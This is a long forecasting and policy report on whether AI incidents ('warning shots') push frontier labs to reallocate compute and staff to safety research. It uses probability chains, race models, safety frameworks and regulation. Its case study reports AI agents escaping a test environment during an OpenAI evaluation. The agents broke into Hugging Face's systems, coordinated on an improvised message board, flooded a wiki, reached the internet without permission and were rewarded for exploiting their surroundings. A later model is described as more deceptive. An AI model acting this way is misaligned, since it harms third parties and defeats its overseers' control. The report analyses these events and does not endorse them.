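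Broader data on AI incidents do not settle how often the fifth link holds. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 incident entries from three public databases, using one news article per entry, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. In each database, 77% to 81% of the classified entries included at least one of four kinds of response: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, or avoidance and denial. They warn that a reported response may be only an announcement. News coverage probably also overrepresents lawsuits and bans relative to changes in research budgets, which few reporters can see.

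For the fifth link, a forecaster needs data on staff transfers and compute use, broken down by purpose, because a lab could respond vigorously to an incident and still spend everything on better-isolated test environments rather than safety research.

Failure at the sixth link is harder to notice. Borrowed staff go back to their old teams, or total research compute grows and safety research does not keep up. OpenAI paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release, and the pause lasted two weeks. Its new monitoring requirements may last longer, because someone would have to decide to repeal them. The nearest equivalents for research are permanent posts and a multi-year compute allocation. The most informative time to check whether safety research has kept its resources is when paused training resumes and the other teams want their chips back.

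### Multiplying the links

Write L1 to L6 for the six links. The probability that a warning shot leads to a large reallocation along this path is

P(L1|W) × P(L2|W, L1) × P(L3|W, L1, L2) × … × P(L6|W, L1, …, L5).

Each factor is conditional on the warning shot having happened and every earlier link having held, so it can differ from how often that link holds on its own. If the six links are independent and each holds 80% of the time, the chain holds with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

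Now suppose that two thirds of labs are responsive and one third are unresponsive. Each link holds with probability 0.95 at a responsive lab and 0.5 at an unresponsive one. The average for any one link is still 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the whole chain now holds with probability 2/3 × 0.95⁶ + 1/3 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.50. This is nearly twice the probability if each link held at 0.8 for every lab, which is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

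This happens because the unresponsive labs drop out early, so the cases that reach the later links come mostly from responsive labs:

| Link | Share of remaining cases at responsive labs | Chance that the link holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 79% | 86% |
| 3 | 88% | 90% |
| 4 | 93% | 92% |
| 5 | 96% | 93% |
| 6 | 98% | 94% |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.50, so the formula was right and the mistake was to enter 0.8 six times. In practice, the shared cause might be a chief executive who already worries about AI risk, or a board that can overrule the chief executive. A forecaster who knows which type of lab had the incident should replace 0.50 with the figure for that type, which is about 74% for a responsive lab and less than 2% for an unresponsive one.

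A factor that makes one link more likely can also make another less likely. Good monitoring makes leaders more likely to hear of an incident, but it may also convince them that their existing safety work is good enough. The probability of the whole chain would then be lower than if the links were independent.

Sometimes the wording of the question already settles the early links. Under the model criteria in the previous section, the question opens only when a lab publicly confirms an incident, and by then both leaders and outsiders know about it. Multiplying the probabilities of all six links would therefore include doubts that no longer apply. If the other four links are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the answer is 0.41, not the 0.26 that comes from multiplying all six at 0.8.

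### Other routes to the same budget

The chain leaves out some ways of reaching the same result. The most obvious is that a lab reallocates before any outsider hears of the incident, perhaps because the incident alarmed its leaders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders learn of 90% of incidents and that outsiders learn of 60% of those. Suppose also that the remaining links hold 30% of the time if outsiders know and 10% of the time if they don't. The public path then contributes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162 to the probability of reallocation, and the private path contributes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036, for a total of about 0.20. A forecast that counted only the public path would miss nearly a fifth of the reallocations.

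Pressure can also come from several groups. Staff can threaten to leave, regulators to impose rules, customers to cancel contracts and investors to withhold money, and any one of these threats might be enough. If each group independently had a 30% chance of pressing hard, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The true figure would probably be lower, because all four groups react to the same news.

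Not all of this pressure favours research. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A lab could grant that request in full without moving any compute to safety research. Leaders who want to satisfy a regulator, however, might expand safety research even if they already thought it was adequate, which would bypass the fourth link. Each branch therefore needs its own estimate of where the money would go.

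### MIRI's criteria for a successful warning shot

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to frontier AI development, published its own list of conditions in 2026. Most of the eight correspond to something in the chain:

| Criterion | What it requires | Closest link |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | None; it concerns P(W) |
| Timely | It comes early enough for people to respond | None; it is part of the definition of a warning shot |
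| Visceral | People notice it, and it makes an impression | 2 |
| Sudden | It happens too fast for people to get used to it | 2 and 4 |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what its audience believed | 4 |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | 3 |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | 4, loosely |
| Response availability | A workable response already exists, with well-placed advocates | 5 |

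MIRI's attribution test is easier to satisfy than the third link. If a criminal used a chatbot to shut down a power grid, the incident would pass the test because people would see that AI was involved, but a lab could reasonably call it misuse and spend the money on blocking such users.

The larger difference is the backlash criterion. MIRI wants policy that would avert human extinction, and that requires people to turn against building more powerful AI. A lab's budget can change without that hostility. Its leaders might double the share spent on safety because they think that is the only way to keep building. MIRI expects that after a big AI-assisted cyberattack, people would mostly call for more AI in cyber defence. That would be a failure by MIRI's standard, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the lab involved would expand safety research. So MIRI's doubts about successful warning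 shots are not a low estimate of P(R|W).

The criterion about an available response carries over better. *Will there be warning shots?* points out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A safety team that already has a costed research plan could similarly use an incident to get it funded.

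### Errors in staged estimates

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance about 2%. After Trump had passed the first four, prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, while Silver's figures implied 25%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

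Yudkowsky describes three errors. People do not fully imagine how different the world would look if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. The two types of lab illustrate the first error and the tree corrects for the second, but the third is harder to guard against. If a forecaster split each of the six links in two and again gave every piece 0.8, the answer would fall from 26% to 7% without any new information. To leave the answer unchanged, each half would need about 0.89, and few people can judge probabilities that finely.

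Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way seems too strong. His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his numbers were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. In a discussion of the post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

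A commenter defended part of the criticism. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, something surprising must have happened, such as cryonics becoming a big industry, and most of the later obstacles would then look smaller too. Few people manage to adjust every later estimate for a surprise like that. Similarly, if a lab got past the fourth link when nobody expected it to, forecasters would need to revise their estimates for the later links, and few would do so fully.

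*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is the closest precedent for a chain of this kind. Carlsmith gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the earlier ones, which multiply to about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He doubted the fourth premise, that deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage, partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first, and the premise holds only if people don't respond to them adequately. He treated the 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Using low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%.

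Carlsmith knew of the objections and also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%. The agreement is a little reassuring, although he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same three premises and got 77%. He thought even that was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Both used three premises, so the gap between 5% and 77% must come mostly from different beliefs about AI. Carlsmith also notes that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go right.

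Lists can raise estimates as well as lower them. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge an event more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen, and less likely when the description spells out the alternatives. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above", and "none of the above" averaged 50%. Others saw a longer list, which named three of the diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. They gave the same set of possibilities 69%. In a second experiment, four groups of expert physicians each judged one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. Only one outcome could happen, but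 the average probabilities added up to 164%.

Auditors show the same effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments*, experienced staff of large accounting firms judged a possibility more than twice as likely when the researchers divided it into four parts. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* found that judged probabilities sometimes add up to less than they should, so there is no standard correction to apply.

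Readers tend to think a reallocation unlikely after seeing a list of six ways it could fail, and likely after seeing a list of staff revolts, regulators' orders and worried investors. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For a lab, that means writing out the routes to a larger safety share as fully as the obstacles. It also helps to estimate P(R|W) directly before looking at the links. If the direct estimate is 30% and the product of the link probabilities is 5%, the forecaster should find out which link accounts for the difference before trusting either number.

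## What pushes a lab's leaders to move resources, and what holds them back

Leaders who accept that their safety research falls short still have to decide whether expanding it is worth the cost. Suppose a lab is worth $2 trillion, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave as a possible value for Anthropic when it goes public. The other numbers here are invented. A bigger safety programme would cost $10 billion in lost progress and remove a tenth of the risk of an accident that destroys the company. If the leaders put that risk at 2%, the programme saves an expected $4 billion (0.2% of $2 trillion), and they turn it down. If a warning shot convinces them that the risk is 10%, it saves an expected $20 billion, and they approve it.

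The warning shot in this example changes only the leaders' estimate of the risk. A real one could also change the programme's cost, for instance if rivals slow down too, or add benefits, such as keeping staff who would otherwise leave. The calculation also includes only the company's own losses, so leaders who care about harm to everyone else would approve the programme at a lower level of risk.

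### Competition

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far teams cut safety when they race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. With probability *s* the winner's AI works, worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

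Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, *se*/μ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same μ and *e*, it is 80%. If the two teams instead halve their enmity to 0.5, both choose full safety.

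Suppose a warning shot makes one of two hostile teams more careful while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5. If the careful team moves to 0.6, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40.5%, but its AI is more likely to work if it wins, so its expected payoff barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.243. If it moves all the way to 1, its expected payoff halves to 0.125. In this model, competition therefore discourages large safety improvements much more than small ones. A safety level is not a share of compute, so these numbers don't apply to the threshold for a large reallocation, but the pattern may.

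The size of the lab's lead also matters to the forecast. In the model, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to full safety. A lab with a comfortable lead can therefore give up some of it to take precautions. But more information does not make the race safer overall. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once teams know their own capabilities, and it stays at 67% if they also know everyone else's.

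Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams already know exactly how dangerous each safety level is, so teams in their model cannot learn about the danger from a warning shot. But even leaders who learn the danger may keep racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though success has a negative expected value.

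Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one lab can reduce the chance of catastrophe by slowing down alone. In its scenario, three labs each put 50% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule does.

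Gan attributes most of the difference to the commercial reward for arriving early. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by 0.083, while labs acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. However, Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose 50% research. The result therefore shows how strong the commercial reward would have to be to explain such a fast race, but is not evidence that it is that strong. The gap also shrinks from 33-fold to about sevenfold if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

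Labs can move substantial resources into safety research without slowing the race. When Gan raises safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's compute, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54%. Safety's share of research compute rises from 9% (5/55) to 25%, so a forecast question would resolve yes even though capability research used 50% more compute.

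Some leaders also think that staying ahead is good for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively from the frontier. Amodei lists sacrifices the company has made for safety, including strict filters on biology questions, so this belief clearly doesn't rule them all out. But it makes slower capability research look bad for safety as well as for the business. A warning shot that alarms several labs at once would weaken that argument, because each would have less reason to expect the others to overtake it.

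### Customers or capability research

A lab can also free up compute for safety research by serving its customers less. Gan's other model, used earlier to calculate how much compute each source must give up, can be used to compare this with cutting capability research. In the model, a single lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator chooses the split that most reduces the chance of catastrophe without exceeding a cap on the services customers lose or delaying any new capability by more than 12 months. Knowledge from safety research accumulates in the model and lowers the danger at every later stage.

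Moving compute from serving customers to safety research doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but makes customers wait longer for better models. The delay also means the lab needs its research chips for longer before development ends and it might use them to serve customers.

Gan finds that which source is cheaper depends on this last cost. If customers could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once development ends, the regulator should take the extra safety compute from customers. Below that level, it should also take some from capability research.

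With customer losses capped at 11.5% of the services they would have received during development, the best fixed splits are:

| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | 9% |
| Customers can use the freed chips | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% | 23% |
| Customers cannot use them | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% | 26% |

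Either change would more than double the safety share. Doing more of the customer-funded safety work early would lower the chance of catastrophe further, to about 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

Whether a lab would lose less by taking compute for safety from capability research or from customers depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64% of the lab's compute, the lab would lose less by taking it from research, however much compute customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. This suggests that Anthropic would lose less by taking compute from research, but the remaining spending, at least 73%, also covers free users and internal work, so research's share could be below 64%.

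Gan's risk figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real danger. The model assumes that the danger ends when development does, that the regulator can see how the lab uses its chips and enforce rules on that use, and that the lab has no aims of its own. It represents the lab's rivals as a fixed deadline.

Real leaders may therefore make the opposite choice. Anthropic reports in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic values additional research compute more than the revenue that compute would earn from customers. If so, its leaders might respond to a warning shot by rationing customers' compute further and leaving capability research alone. Tighter usage limits would be a sign of this, but could equally mean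 that capability research was growing.

### Safety frameworks

Frontier labs publish safety frameworks describing what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards before release once a model reached "High" capability, and during development once it reached "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's framework also links protective measures to capability levels.

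A lab that has promised to pause or add safeguards when its models reach certain thresholds will find it harder to do nothing, since breaking the promise in public will make it look dishonest. But the thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, so an incident triggers them only if it reveals a capability or a weak safeguard that the lab had missed. Even then, the lab can keep its promise without doing any research.

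A forecaster who knows only that a lab has paused knows little about its safety share, which depends heavily on how the lab uses its compute during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's two models, includes a pause in which all research stops, including safety research, and customers get all the compute. In another kind of pause, the compute from capability research goes to safety research, which then makes up 100% of research compute.

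In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitments to slow or stop AI development on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on, and Amodei has since defended the change as necessary flexibility.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster thought 40% of possible warning shots at Anthropic would trigger the pause commitment. The forecaster expected a large reallocation after half of those and after 10% of the rest. The probability of a large reallocation given a warning shot, P(R|W), was then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. If the forecaster thinks the weaker policy would lead to a large reallocation in only 20% of the cases that would have triggered the commitment, the estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 14%.

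These numbers are invented, but an estimate that relied on the old commitment clearly needs to come down. It probably shouldn't fall to 10%, because Anthropic still has a published policy that critics can hold it to, and it delayed a training run in November 2026 when no such commitment was in force. The withdrawal is also evidence that other labs may drop their voluntary promises, so a forecaster looking a year or two ahead should multiply the effect of any such promise by the chance that it will still exist when the incident happens.

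### Staff who leave

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and said that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger's statement may matter more than the resignation, because it is close to the admission that would be the best evidence for the fourth link in the chain from incident to budget. However, it came from the head of a research team, not from the people who set the budget.

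In early October David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and pointed to the Hugging Face breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, although nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

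There is no public evidence that either resignation changed a safety budget. The most concrete leadership change came in the week of Coxon's post, when Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Christiano, who introduced the idea of a warning shot in 2019 and once led alignment work at OpenAI, could press for more safety research in those roles, but his appointment does not itself allocate more compute to it.

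Resignations by safety researchers also directly reduce safety's share of a lab's research staff. If 10 of the 60 safety researchers at a lab with 1,000 researchers leave, that share falls from 6% to about 5%. The people most willing to resign may also be the ones who argued hardest internally for safety compute. Threatening to leave probably raises the safety budget more than leaving does, at least if the lab would struggle to replace the people making the threat. Outsiders rarely see those threats, so a count of resignations is a poor measure of staff pressure.

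### Laws and government commitments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
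- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, covers much the same incidents but gives developers 72 hours.

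These thresholds would exclude many warning shots. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so under the California law it would probably have to qualify as deception. OpenAI could dispute whether agents that improvised a message board were deceiving it, and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe. Reports to California are also confidential, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries, so a report may put pressure on a lab's leaders without the public learning about it.

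Neither law requires a lab to do any safety research. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report incidents. A lab can meet those duties with lawyers, evaluators and a good logging system. A law could still help indirectly by putting every lab under the same obligation, and the race models suggest that a shared obligation matters. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.

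The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, asks more of the companies' internal organization. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
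3. An independent auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

In December the companies and the administration added deadlines to their accord, which is voluntary and has no penalties. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 also reports, in *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), that a roadmap for technical controls is due by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Board reviews are also due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

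The accord does not require safety research either. Gan notes that it sets no amount of compute for such research, and this report's definition counts monitoring and audits as operating costs. They could even take people away from research, because both need people who can tell whether a model is deceiving its overseers. The accord could lead to research in one indirect way. The companies agreed to fix the problems that their controls and auditors find, and to ensure that their models do not break into other systems. If an auditor finds a problem that no existing method can fix, a company can honestly comply only by looking for a new method.

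The accord is also some evidence about what warning shots lead to. Mascellino notes that the wording about break-ins followed disclosures by three signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed outside systems without permission. The companies promised controls, and the incidents seem to have influenced that promise.

### How fast resources can move, and what they would buy

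Compute is fairly easy to redirect. In its filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, customers and internal use, although it warns that some leased or dedicated equipment may not suit changed needs. The company plans this compute as a total rather than by workload, so if its leaders ordered a doubling of safety compute, they could find it hard to tell whether it had happened.

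Labs can move staff between products quickly, but moving researchers into safety work takes longer. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini and diverted people from planned products to ChatGPT, which the company already knew how to improve. Someone who moves from training models to alignment research may have the right technical skills but still need a research question and a supervisor.

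In the earlier example of a lab with 60 safety researchers out of 1,000, doubling the share means adding 60 people, or one newcomer for each experienced researcher, which seems manageable within a year. If the lab also grows to 1,500 researchers that year, it needs 180 in safety, and each experienced researcher has to take on two newcomers. AI agents that do research might ease this limit, though people would still have to check their work.

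Leaders may also doubt that doubling the safety budget would double the results. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Under these assumptions, doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% of the total speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it does so by half. Nobody has measured these returns, and some experts think safety research could use much more money. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

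Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan could be used to argue for spending much more, but it could also lead a sceptical finance chief to ask what the money would be for.

Labs can most easily fund safety research that also improves the product, because it slows their progress little or not at all. Gan finds that with this kind of overlap, a given increase in safety compute causes less delay and a smaller loss of services. But the resolution criteria exclude work that also improves capabilities, so some labs will probably respond to a warning shot with useful safety work that does not raise the measured share.

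The table lists observable signs that each force is affecting a lab's decision.

| Force | Effect on a large reallocation | Sign that it is operating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' estimate of the danger | For | Leaders state a higher risk in public, or hold back a product until researchers solve a named problem |
| Competition | Against, especially if one lab acts alone | Leaders cite a rival's launch when they refuse a request for safety compute |
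| Customer demand | Against, if safety compute would come from customers | Sales teams win chips that safety researchers had asked for |
| Safety frameworks | For, but weaker at Anthropic since February 2026 | A lab announces that a model crossed a threshold and says which research must come before it resumes |
| Staff pressure | For, until people leave | Researchers publish joint demands for compute, or senior safety staff obtain new posts for their teams |
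| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Slightly for | A regulator responds to an incident report by asking about research |
| White House accord | Mainly towards controls and audits | An auditor reports a fault that existing methods cannot fix |
| Shortage of people and projects | Against a fast increase | Safety posts stay open for months, or safety teams leave some of their compute unused |

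## The OpenAI containment failures of 2026 and what the labs changed

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later called the incident a warning shot. Its response is the most fully documented public example so far of what a frontier lab does after one, so it is the best available test of the six links. The test is messy because, within three weeks of admitting responsibility, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, and that finding justified several of the same measures.

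| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
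| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest models |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a slowdown and wider monitoring |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the incident |
| September 20 | An agent again gets onto the internet without permission |
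| September 25 | OpenAI reports the new failure and pauses training a second time |
| September 28 | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 23 | OpenAI describes stronger containment for resuming frontier training |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

### Missed signs and a new rule for stopping tests

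OpenAI staff had at least three chances to catch the problem before the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in late May. The June 27 alert is more worrying. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff then decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Better detection alone would not have fixed this failure, because they had much of the relevant information and judged the situation tolerable.

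For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when a test went on unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. The company has also written down who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it.

The September failure gives some evidence that information about failures now comes out faster. About eight weeks passed between the late-May observation and OpenAI's disclosure in July, whereas in September the company published a technical report five days after the event. But the September failure was much less serious, and many people were watching by then.

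The first link also depends on employees being willing to raise concerns. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired argue that their treatment will scare colleagues out of speaking up, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI rejects that account. If the researchers are right, the company has improved its alarms but made employees, who are one check on those alarms, less likely to speak up.

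### How outsiders found out

Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own models were behind it. OpenAI soon faced pressure for details. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the incident at a press event, and the next day the company promised a technical report once its review was complete (Fortune, 2026). By late August the Alabama attorney general's office had sent the company a subpoena.

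OpenAI also asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That week covers most of the break-in but not the late-May observation, the June alert or the July 5 repairs, so outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the early signs.

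Another episode became public only because outside researchers went looking. In early September they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By late September the company had admitted to dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

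The second link clearly held, at first because the agents harmed a company that was free to talk about it, and later because researchers searched public websites for traces. A forecaster who generalizes from this case would probably overestimate how often the second link holds.

### From a security problem to an alignment problem

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and filed the announcement under security. The company also acknowledged that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, in one sentence near the end of a list of repairs. Three days later, a spokesperson called the incident an important moment for AI safety.

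OpenAI's account changed most on August 26, about five weeks after its first disclosure. Its investigators reported that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the intended tools did not work, and that some had received rewards after doing so. OpenAI had now traced the failure beyond the security flaws to the models' behaviour, and that behaviour to its own training, as the third link requires.

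Much of the rest of the industry continued to treat the incident as a security problem. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many of the same companies had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models that anyone can download. These companies saw the incident as a reason to spend more on cyber defence, and perhaps as a threat to their business, but not as a reason to study why models misbehave.

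OpenAI's leaders certainly concluded that their existing rules were inadequate, but it is harder to judge whether they thought the same of their safety research. On August 18 OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework, and that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because new capabilities make AI models hard to assess so rigorously, which is close to admitting that the necessary methods do not exist yet.

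The strongest evidence for the fourth link is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A lab that gives up a product because of alignment results, with rivals close behind, probably doesn't think its methods are good enough.

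OpenAI's response can also be read less favorably. The company described its alignment response in August as an acceleration of existing work, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*. In those weeks, OpenAI may have found a better method, or it may have applied the old ones more thoroughly and got a model that passed. The second would mean that its leaders saw a shortage of effort or care rather than a gap in research. The fourth link probably held, but less firmly than the public statements suggest.

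### What moved into safety research

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), a *TIME* article published the day OpenAI announced the slowdown, reported that the company had "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI said it had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, which supports this report. But none of the company's August posts gives the number of people or amount of compute that moved into alignment research, and no such figure seems to have appeared since.

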